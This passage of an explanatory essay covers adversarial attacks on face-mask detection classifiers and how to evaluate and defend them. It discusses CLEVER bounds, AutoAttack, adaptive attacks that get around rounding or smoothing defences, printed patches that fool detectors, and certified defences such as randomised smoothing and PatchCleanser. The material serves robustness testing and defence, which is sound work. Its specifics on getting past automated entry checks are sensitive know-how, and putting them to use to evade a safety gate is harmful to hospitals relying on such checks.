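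An attack can only show that a change of a certain size is enough. A better attack might need less, so the measured minimum is an upper bound on the true one, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates a lower bound without running an attack. It rests on the formula

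β = min over j of ( f_c(x) − f_j(x) ) / L_j,

where f_c(x) is the score of the label the model gives, f_j(x) is the score of another label j, and L_j is the fastest rate at which the gap between them can change near the picture. The hospital visitor with a mask below the nose had scores of 3.0 for "incorrectly masked" and 1.0 for "correctly masked", a gap of 2.0. If the gap can't shrink by more than 40 points per unit of L2 distance, no change smaller than 2.0 / 40 = 0.05 will open the gate.

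The bound is exact for the linear mask checker used to explain FGSM. If each pixel can change by at most epsilon, the score can change by at most 150,528 × 0.002 × epsilon, or about 301 × epsilon. An image with a score of 2 therefore keeps its label until epsilon reaches 2 / 301 ≈ 0.0066, which is why an epsilon of 0.009 was enough to flip it.

Nobody knows L_j exactly for a deep network, so CLEVER computes gradients at random points around the picture and estimates the steepest slope using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes one version for a chosen target label and another that takes the lowest score over all wrong labels. The targeted version is the appropriate one for a gate.

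Weng and colleagues found that CLEVER scores agreed well with the sizes of changes made by strong attacks on several networks, including MobileNet. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that the score only estimates a bound and does not guarantee it. If the model's gradients are uninformative around the picture, a problem called gradient masking, the random samples miss the steep places and the score comes out too high. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded by adapting the score to networks whose input passes through a step with no usable gradient. This addresses one cause of masking, but the score is still an estimate, whereas certified accuracy rests on a proof for each picture.

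### Standard attack suites

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, because an attacker deliberately searches for a disturbance that makes the system fail. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one random disturbance in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

A mask detector's measured robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used to test it. Sheikh and Zafar attacked mask classifiers built on MobileNetV2, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B2. FGSM reduced their accuracies to between 14% and 16%, while PGD reduced all three to 0%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the models' robustness.

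Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to take this choice away from the tester. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, on the usual loss.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong labels, on a different loss.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change.
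- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice epsilon. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, it restarts from the best image so far.

The second loss deals with overconfident models. If someone multiplies all the visitor's raw scores by 100, they become 300, 100 and 50. The label stays the same, but softmax now gives the wrong labels probabilities so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient of the usual loss is then zero as well, and FGSM leaves the picture unchanged. Croce and Hein instead use

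DLR = −( z_y − highest other score ) / ( z₁ − z₃ ),

where z_y is the right label's score and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. This is −2.0/2.5 = −0.8 for the original scores and −200/250 = −0.8 for the inflated ones, so the attack still has a slope to climb.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on more than 50 defended models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark.

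AutoAttack needs changes to work on a mask classifier. The targeted version of its DLR loss divides by z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2, and a model with three labels has no fourth score. With two labels, even the untargeted version fails. A tester can instead use the plain gap between the target's score and the right label's score, much as Carlini and Wagner did. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes AutoAttack's targeted variants as very effective but computationally demanding. They take less time on a mask checker with three labels, which has only two wrong labels to target for each picture, than in Croce and Hein's tests, which target nine.

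Results from several attacks have to be combined picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools the detector on pictures 1 to 60 of 100, and another fools it on pictures 41 to 90. Robust accuracy is 40% against the first attack and 50% against the second, but an attacker who can try both fools the detector on 90 pictures, so the correct figure is 10%.

### Attacking a defended model afresh

Fixed attacks can fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose a developer protects the linear mask checker by rounding every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.520 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The developer then reports that accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy.

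An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if it weren't there, then shift each pixel value by the usual 0.009 in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the pixel values are spread evenly, about 9% of them cross a rounding threshold, and each of those changes by 0.1. The average shift is 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009, the same as without the defence, so the model is as weak as before even though the rounding has stopped the test from working.

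This is a simple adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Carlini and colleagues think results against attackers who don't know the defence are of very limited use. They rely on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except a small, easily replaced secret such as a key. A hospital can't count on keeping its defence secret if it bought the same product as everyone else.

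Even testers who try to follow this advice often stop too early. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their developers had tested with some kind of adaptive attack. The researchers got around all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks than the developers had used. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

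Croce and Hein present AutoAttack, their suite of attacks, only as a minimal test for any new defence. A mask checker that fails it needs no further testing. If the checker passes, someone who has studied how it works still has to attack it, because Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Sheikh and Zafar report that their retrained model did very well on "the images that once fooled it", which suggests that they may have reused images computed against the old model. If so, its 92% accuracy shows that the model learned to handle those images. Testing it against a new attack would require images computed from the retrained model's own gradients.

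Some warning signs can be spotted without knowing how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that an attack with many steps beats one with a single step, and that doubling the number of steps doesn't improve it further. An attack that uses gradients should also beat one that doesn't. If the gradient-free attack does better, the model is probably masking its gradients.

### From pictures to people

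A camera films a visitor for several seconds, so an attack should be measured across a series of frames as well as on single pictures. If an attack works on a share s of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it works on all n frames is sⁿ. For an attack that works on 90% of frames, the chance of success on ten frames is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. Nearly two thirds of attackers would therefore set off an alarm that needs only one "unmasked" frame.

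Under a majority vote, the attacker needs at least six of the ten frames, and the chance is

Σ (10 choose k) · sᵏ · (1 − s)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10,

which is 99.8% for the same attack. A badly designed gate might even open on the first "correctly masked" frame.

| Success on one frame | Attacker needs all ten frames | Needs at least six | Needs only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
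| 50% | 0.1% | 38% | 99.9% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 0.01% | 65% |

The alarm rule can matter more than how often the attack works on a single frame. An attack that works on 10% of frames beats the most lenient gate about two times in three, while one that works on 90% of frames usually fails against the strictest alarm. The strictest rule also causes more false alarms, because the checker's ordinary errors add up. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of frames showing properly masked people, about 10% of those people will set off the alarm within ten frames.

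Real frames are not independent, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same face, at the same angle and in the same light. An attack that works on one will probably work on the next. In an extreme case, a patch works on every frame for nine visitors in ten and on none for the tenth. Its success rate per frame is still 90%, but now 90% of visitors get through under each of the three rules.

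The chance that a detector misses a face for ten frames in a row depends on how its detections are spread through the video. In Ma and colleagues' video at 90 centimetres, the detector found the patched face in 19 of 352 frames. If detections were independent from frame to frame, a ten-frame stretch would have a 57% chance of containing none. If all 19 came in one run in the middle of the video, 92% of ten-frame stretches would contain none. The total alone is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

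For the same reason, the 1,000 frames behind each miss rate in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* are not 1,000 independent tests. A better unit is one person walking past the camera once. *Adversarial Mask* comes close to this by also reporting one result per wearer.

### Testing with wearers

Counting people makes samples small, so measured success rates are imprecise. The optimised fabric mask in *Adversarial Mask* worked for 29 of 30 wearers, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 83% to 99.9%. If none of 30 wearers gets past a mask check, the true pass rate could still be nearly 10%, because an attack with that rate would fail for all 30 about 4% of the time. Ruling out a pass rate of 1% would take about 300 wearers with no passes.

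The wearers should also differ in skin tone, face shape and facial hair, and the patch must not have been optimised on the same people unless the attacker could do that too. Distances, angles and light should match those at the entrance, including the conditions least favourable to the patch.

Every attack needs a control. For a patch worn on a bare face, the control should be an ordinary pattern of the same size, worn in the same place by the same people. If 12 of 40 wearers pass with the optimised patch and 9 pass with a piece of flowered paper, the optimisation accounts for at most a small part of the result, and the rest may come from covering the mouth.

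Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes a lot of work. Thirty people, three distances, three kinds of light, two angles and three coverings make 1,620 walks. Repeating the same light and pose for each covering is also nearly impossible.

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using CARLA, a driving simulator. They put the patterns from 23 published attacks on virtual people, vehicles and traffic signs, and ran 48 object detectors on the resulting pictures. They tested each attack on people or vehicles with 7,200 pictures, which combined ten kinds of weather with different positions, distances and viewing angles. They used the same conditions for every attack. As controls, they included one set of pictures with clean objects and another with random noise on the objects.

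Lian and colleagues calculate success as

1 − (score under attack) / (score on clean pictures).

They prefer recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, because it directly measures how many objects an attack hides. Dividing by the clean score corrects for objects the detector would have missed without the attack. The detector missed 72% of the unoptimised faced masks that Zhu and colleagues tested, but their success rate by this formula was 69% because the detector also missed some plain masks.

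Most attacks on person detectors had success rates below 20%, while some on vehicles exceeded 70%. The attacks also did worse than in their original papers. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because the newer detectors are more robust and the benchmark covers harder conditions. The second reason implies that a patch study done in one room at one camera distance may overstate how well the attack works elsewhere.

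The benchmark doesn't test face masks, and a simulator can't show how printing or creased cloth changes a pattern. Schack and colleagues' lamp experiment suggests that simulated light can make an attack look more effective than it is. Simulation is better suited to comparing many attacks fairly, and then real wearers can test the best few.

### A protocol for a mask check

The following steps would measure how well an attack gets people past a particular check.

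| Step | Have tests on mask detectors done it? |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker wants, knows and may change | Partly. Sheikh and Zafar state full access and a range of epsilon, and Ul Haque and colleagues state partial knowledge, but both measure success by accuracy |
| Report clean accuracy, then count which label each face gets under attack | Clean accuracy yes. No count of false passes appears to be published |
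| Attack faces that should be stopped, aiming at "correctly masked", with repeated steps and rising epsilon | Partly. Sheikh and Zafar tested nine values of epsilon with untargeted FGSM, and later used PGD |
| Attack any defended model afresh, using knowledge of the defence | Apparently not |
| Run the whole system on video and count people under its real alarm rule | Partly. Haque ran FGSM on live video but reported accuracy |
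| Test at least 30 wearers at realistic distances, angles and light | No. Zhu and colleagues printed masks for 20 faces, but nobody wore them. *Adversarial Mask* had 30 wearers, in a test of face recognition |
| Include an ordinary pattern of the same size as a control | Partly. Zhu and colleagues compared optimised faced masks with plain and unoptimised ones, but only for false alarms |

The missing count of false passes is the easiest of these gaps to close, because anyone who still has the attacked pictures and the model can count them without a new experiment.

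## Which defences help?

Developers can try to protect a mask check by changing its training, the pictures it receives or the system around it. In a hospital exercise, Masís tries to defend a mask classifier by smoothing the picture and retraining the classifier on attacked pictures. Packt's *Defending against targeted attacks with preprocessing* lists detecting attacks and redesigning the model as further options against evasion attacks.

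### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on clean pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each picture:

min over θ of the average over pictures of ( max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ; x + δ, y) ),

where θ stands for the weights and δ for the change. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Suppose one set of weights gives a bare face a loss of 0.1 when clean and 5.0 under the worst attack, while another set gives 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training prefers the first set and adversarial training the second, which is why the defence often costs some accuracy on clean pictures.

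Sheikh and Zafar computed FGSM images from their finished classifier, using several epsilons for each picture, then added these images to the clean ones and retrained the model. They hoped that a range of epsilons would protect the model better than a single value. Because memory was limited, they used only a random subset of the training data. Their procedure was simpler than the software's normal one, which attacks each batch of pictures using the current weights and updates the weights before attacking the next batch.

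| Epsilon | Original accuracy | Retrained accuracy | Original loss | Retrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.83% | 93.79% | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 75.12% | 92.87% | 1.25 | 0.59 |
| 0.003 | 45.20% | 92.70% | 3.91 | 0.61 |
| 0.005 | 26.59% | 92.62% | 5.54 | 0.63 |
| 0.007 | 18.52% | 92.05% | 6.46 | 0.66 |
| 0.009 | 14.53% | 92.13% | 6.98 | 0.69 |

Sheikh and Zafar also report that the model's score fell from 95.78% to 92.79% when they evaluated it on the modified dataset. The 95.78% presumably comes from clean pictures, since the original model would have scored much lower on attacked ones.

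Retraining lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about two percentage points, but the loss on those pictures more than quadrupled. The retrained model evidently assigns lower scores to its answers, so a gate with a high minimum score might stop more people who are wearing their masks properly.

### Were the attacked test images new?

Sheikh and Zafar illustrate the defence with at least one reused attacked picture, which fooled the original model but which the retrained model labels correctly. Their algorithm uses the original model to compute the attacked training images, and they don't describe using the retrained model to compute new test images.

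The losses also suggest that the retrained model was tested on old adversarial images, made to fool the original model. As epsilon rose from 0 to 0.001, the original model's loss rose by 1.12 and the retrained model's by only 0.008, about 140 times less. If the attack had used the retrained model's own gradients, retraining would have had to make the loss about 140 times flatter. A small rise is unsurprising with old images, because their noise was computed from the original model's gradients.

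The original model's accuracies under attack correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 1,053. The retrained model's don't, but all nine would fit a test set of 1,220 pictures. The two models may therefore have been tested on different pictures, which would make the comparison less exact than it looks.

The retrained model could still be fairly robust, since an epsilon of 0.009 allows only small changes to an image and adversarial training can protect against changes of that size. But the 92% figure can't establish this if the test images were made before the model was retrained.

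### Why a defence against FGSM may fail against PGD

Even a new FGSM attack would be a weak test, because its single step can overshoot a peak in the loss that an iterative attack would find.

Training on FGSM images can create such peaks, because it lowers the loss only at the points that FGSM generates. *Plug-And-Pipeline* calls this gradient masking, in which the model prevents the attack from generating strong examples during training but then often does poorly against examples made with another model. According to *Towards Adversarial Robustness for Multi-Mode Data through Metric Learning*, the basic iterative method defeated early FGSM-based training, and researchers then turned to training with PGD.

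Training on a range of epsilons, as Sheikh and Zafar did, may flatten some of these peaks, since some training images would land near them. But FGSM uses the same signs at every epsilon, so all the attacked copies of a picture lie on one straight line (apart from any clipping at black or white). PGD recomputes the signs after each step and can leave that line. In Sheikh and Zafar's later study, PGD reduced three undefended mask classifiers to 0% accuracy, so it is the obvious attack to try on a defended one.

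Training with PGD takes more computing than training with FGSM. Ten-step PGD needs eleven backpropagations per batch, ten to make the attack and one to adjust the weights, while FGSM needs two. The extra computing is probably practical for a mask classifier, which is trained on far fewer pictures than a general image model.

The choice of network may matter too. On skin-lesion photographs, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* found that adversarial training worked well for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, but that networks designed for phones, such as MobileNetV2, were much harder to defend. Many mask checkers use the MobileNet family because it runs on cheap hardware. The difference has not been tested on masked faces, but it is a reason not to assume that adversarial training will protect every network.

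Packt's *Evaluating adversarial robustness* also relies on FGSM to compare Masís's original and retrained classifiers, so it could miss the same weakness to repeated attacks.

### Smoothing the picture

Spatial smoothing changes the picture just before classification. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel's value with the middle value in a small window around it. If a pixel has a value of 0.95 and its eight neighbours are near 0.50, the filter changes it to about 0.50. An attack that changes a few isolated pixels therefore has little effect.

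FGSM noise is different because it changes every pixel. In a plain area where all the original values are 0.500, the attacked values are 0.509 and 0.491, and a median filter always outputs one of these two. The noise stays just as strong, but at each pixel it takes the majority sign in the filter's window, which spoils the match between the noise and the model's gradient.

The linear mask checker used earlier to explain FGSM shows how much this can help. If the attack's signs at neighbouring pixels are unrelated, the majority sign among nine pixels matches the middle pixel's sign about 64% of the time. The other 36% of pixels push the score back, so the attack keeps about 27% of its strength. It now moves the score by 0.74 instead of 2.7, so a score of 2 stays positive.

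An attacker who knows about the filter can treat it as the model's first layer. Each output of a median filter is a copy of one input value, so backpropagation can pass the gradient back to that pixel. The resulting attack tends to shift neighbouring pixels in the same direction, because the filter leaves such patterns almost intact. The attacker could also raise epsilon. In the linear example, ordinary FGSM succeeds again despite the filter at an epsilon of about 0.025, or six grey levels.

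A small median filter does little against a printed patch, because a window in the middle of the patch contains only patch pixels. The filter may also erase useful details, such as a strap that might reveal a mask printed with a face. A strap one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3×3 window, so the filter removes it.

Developers can also use smoothing to detect attacks by classifying the picture with and without the filter and raising an alert if the labels differ. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 7 Defenses against Evasion Attacks* (2024) describes detectors that refuse to pass a suspicious picture to the classifier. Refusal suits a gate, which can stay shut while the visitor tries again or a guard comes over. But an attacker who knows about this check can optimise the picture to get the same wrong label with and without the filter.

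### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing offers a proof of robustness instead of a test against particular attacks. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

A small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote by much. If the right label gets a share p of the votes, then after any change with an L2 size of d it still gets at least

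Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share stays above one half as long as d is smaller than the certified radius,

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies of a bare face get the label "unmasked". We can then be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 99.3%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.46 ≈ 0.62. No change with an L2 size below 0.62 can alter the smoothed answer. Certified accuracy at that radius is the share of test pictures that get the right label and have an R of at least 0.62.

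The radius allows only a tiny change if every pixel is altered, because L2 adds up the changes over the whole picture. In a 224 by 224 colour picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.0016, or 0.4 grey levels, reaches the limit. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.009 has an L2 size of about 3.5. To cover that with the same votes, σ would have to be about 1.4, which is more than the full range from black to white and would leave almost none of the face visible.

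A gate can get a more useful guarantee by considering only false passes. If "unmasked" gets 60% of the votes, "incorrectly masked" 39.5% and "correctly masked" 0.5%, the first two labels are nearly tied and the ordinary certified radius is tiny. But for the gate to open, "correctly masked" has to overtake "unmasked". The radius for that is

σ/2 · ( Φ⁻¹(0.600) − Φ⁻¹(0.005) ) ≈ 0.35,

compared with 0.065 for a switch between the first two labels. (This treats the shares as exact. A real certificate would have to allow for the limited number of copies.)

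The 2021 edition of Masís's exercise also uses randomised smoothing to certify robustness, according to Packt's *The preparations*. Packt's closing advice suggests a model that is certifiably robust to the attacks the hospitals expect most. Those attacks are unlikely to be faint noise, since an ordinary visitor can't access the video. A patch that covers a tenth of the picture and typically changes pixels by 0.4 has an L2 size of about 49, far more than randomised smoothing can certify.

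### Covering the patch

An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within one area of the picture. A defender can therefore blank out part of the picture and see whether the answer changes. PatchCleanser, a defence Xiang and Mittal introduce in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, does this directly on the input picture and works with any image classifier.

PatchCleanser places blank rectangles, called covers, over a picture so that at least one completely hides a patch of a given size, wherever it is. For example, an unmasked visitor might wear a patch on one cheek that makes the classifier report "correctly masked". The software classifies the picture once under each cover. Most covers leave the patch visible and still give "correctly masked", but the cover that hides the patch gives "unmasked".

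To check whether this dissenting answer is right or a mistake caused by the cover, the software keeps that cover in place and adds each of the others in turn. If every pair also gives "unmasked", it accepts the dissenting answer. Otherwise it uses the majority answer.

If the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of covers, the defence guarantees that no single patch of the stated size can change the final answer. The cover that hides the patch gives the right label whatever second cover the software adds. The software rejects any wrong dissenting answer, because one of the added covers hides the patch and restores the right label.

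This check takes a lot of computation, since 36 covers make 630 pairs. In *CertMask*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid checking pairs by using a single round in which several covers hide each possible patch. They compared the two methods using a vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into small squares and learns how they relate. One of the datasets, ImageNette, is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and none of the datasets contains a mask-checking task.

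| Dataset | Patch size (share of picture) | Clean accuracy, PatchCleanser / CertMask | Certified accuracy, PatchCleanser / CertMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 84.1% / 84.1% | 66.4% / 77.6% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% / 84.5% | 62.1% / 75.5% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 83.8% / 84.5% | 59.0% / 74.0% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 99.6% / 99.6% | 96.4% / 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% / 98.8% | 89.1% / 96.4% |

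Certified patch defences have improved a lot. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, 2022) cites a top method of the time that certified only 13.9% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image. That method also lowered clean accuracy by 30% and made classification about a hundred times slower.

CertMask's single round is not necessarily cheap. To be sure of hiding a patch of width p with covers of width M, neighbouring covers can be at most M − p apart. For a picture of width L, this takes about

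⌈ L / (M − p) ⌉

covers in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 2% patch in a 224-pixel picture is 32 pixels wide, and Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel covers for it. The spacing is 16 pixels, so 14 × 14 = 196 covers hide every patch once. Their experiments hide each patch six times, which by their formula takes 1,176 covers. A small computer that classifies 50 pictures a second would need more than 20 seconds for one face.

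CertMask's guarantee also looks doubtful. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the number of covers that hide each patch in this setup, CertMask returns that label. If a patch on a bare face produced "correctly masked" under exactly six covers and "unmasked" under the other 1,170, this rule would open the gate. Lyu and colleagues prove how many covers it takes to hide a patch, but not that this vote always picks the right label.

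An attacker might find it hard to fool exactly six covers, but a certificate has to hold in the worst case. CertMask's certified accuracies may therefore overstate what the method guarantees, and some of its lead over PatchCleanser may come from a less demanding check. PatchCleanser's figures are safer to rely on.

### Several patches at once

Hiding one patch isn't enough if the visitor wears two, as participants did in Ma and colleagues' face-detection tests. In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) tested a defence against up to four patches at once on ImageNet. Their method applies a more elaborate median filter, which gives more weight to nearby pixels of similar colour and combines windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. A vision transformer then classifies many partial views of the picture, and the method combines the results.

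With four patches, each covering 1% of the picture, Filtered-ViT had a robust accuracy of 46.3% and a clean accuracy of 79.8%. The next best method, Smoothed-ViT, had 31.2% and 63.3%. Filtered-ViT's robust accuracy was lower, at 36.7%, against a single patch covering 4% of the picture.

These results are weak evidence of how well the filter would work against a patch on a face. Khanal and colleagues put the patches in the corners of the picture, where a face crop usually shows hair or background. They also don't report an attack designed to get through the filter. A 1% patch is about 22 pixels wide, so even the largest window fits inside it, and the filter can blur the pattern but not remove it. Attackers already favour smooth patterns because they print better, and the filter would presumably degrade those less. Salman notes that stronger attacks have broken several earlier patch defences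 that were backed by tests instead of proofs.

### What if the cover hides the nose?

Defences that cover parts of the image probably have particular difficulty with face masks, judging by how they work. Nobody appears to have tested this on a mask classifier.

When a mask is worn below the nose, the nose may be the only evidence that it is worn incorrectly, whereas an ImageNet photograph of a dog still shows a dog when a blank square hides one ear. Two pictures of the same visitor might differ only around the nose, which is bare in one and under the mask in the other. Covering that area makes the pictures identical, so the classifier must give both the same label and gets at least one wrong. PatchCleanser therefore can't certify both.

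A better defence wouldn't help if the patch is allowed to be large enough to cover the nose. The patch can then be a printed piece of mask, which makes the attacked picture identical to one of a properly worn mask, so no classifier can tell them apart.

Patch size is therefore critical. If a face crop shows an area about 20 centimetres wide, a 2% patch is about 3 centimetres wide and CertMask's cover for it is about 4 centimetres. That cover could hide the tip of a nose, but the mouth and chin of a bare face would still be visible. Ma and colleagues' patches measured 5 by 6 centimetres, so each would take up about 7.5% of the crop, and a cover for one could hide a whole mouth. Lyu and colleagues found that larger covers lowered certified accuracy even on ImageNet, from about 76% with 40-pixel covers to 62% with 120-pixel ones.

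A mask checker may also mistake a blank rectangle over a bare mouth for a mask. Lyu and colleagues trained their models on pictures with random squares blanked out. The developer of a mask checker would need to include bare faces blanked out in the same way, so that the model doesn't learn to treat any covered mouth as masked.

Unlike a general classifier, a gate only needs protection from false passes. It could classify the face under each cover and open only if every result is "correctly masked". If an unmasked visitor wears a patch, one cover hides it completely, and the gate stays shut as long as the classifier recognises the bare face around that cover. This needs no second round and no vote, but it causes more false alarms. If each of 196 covers had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a wrong result for a properly masked visitor, the gate would refuse about 18% of them. Larger covers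 would reduce the number of checks but hide more of the face.

### More varied masks in training

Packt also advises Masís's hospital to use masks of many colours and types in its training pictures. This targets ordinary mistakes more than optimised attacks, but visitors can exploit those mistakes without any equipment. In Shield's test, classifiers trained on photographs recognised unusual masks far better than the one trained on drawn blue masks, which is good evidence that realistic variety helps.

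Recolouring drawn masks is easy because the pixels added by the software are already known. It should stop the model from relying on light blue, but it leaves the hard edges and mismatched lighting of a pasted mask. Varied images help only if they represent the place where the system will work, as Packt also points out. A hospital would do better to add photographs taken with consent at its own entrance, including some of badly worn masks.

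Masks printed with a face are harder to handle. Training the model on them as "correctly masked" should reduce false alarms, but it also trains the model to label some faces with a visible mouth as masked. The developer would have to check that the model doesn't start passing bare faces.

### Cameras and people

None of these classifier defences helps if the face detector misses the face. A gate can stay shut until the system has found and checked a face. A system that only sends alerts needs another way to detect people, such as a body detector or a door sensor, so that it can raise an alert when somebody enters without a mask check. AiMASK already detects bodies first. The evidence that such an alert would work is indirect. In Ma and colleagues' videos, patches hid the face from the detector in at least 94.6% of frames, and a person whose face goes undetected for that long while walking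 towards a camera should be easy to flag. Sunglasses, hats and phones would also set off some of these alerts.

A second camera at a different angle could make a patch less effective, as Schack and colleagues' rotation tests suggest, but Ma and colleagues found turned faces easier to hide. If each camera missed an attack 10% of the time and the misses were independent, both would miss it only 1% of the time. The misses won't be independent if both cameras use the same model and see the same patch. A depth sensor may help more than another ordinary camera, since the iPhone's infrared sensor resisted flat patches that fooled its camera app.

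The best place for a second camera may be further inside the building, where it would catch people who wear a mask for ten seconds at the door and then take it off. Improving the classifier at the entrance would not catch them.

Human review works well against patches, because a guard can see a large black-and-white pattern on someone's cheek, but less well against convincing imitations such as the painted mask in Bali. Reviewers also miss false passes if they check only flagged people, as AiMASK's staff did. A hospital that is allowed to keep pictures could have staff check those of a random sample of accepted visitors as well. If 1% of accepted visitors had no properly worn mask, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
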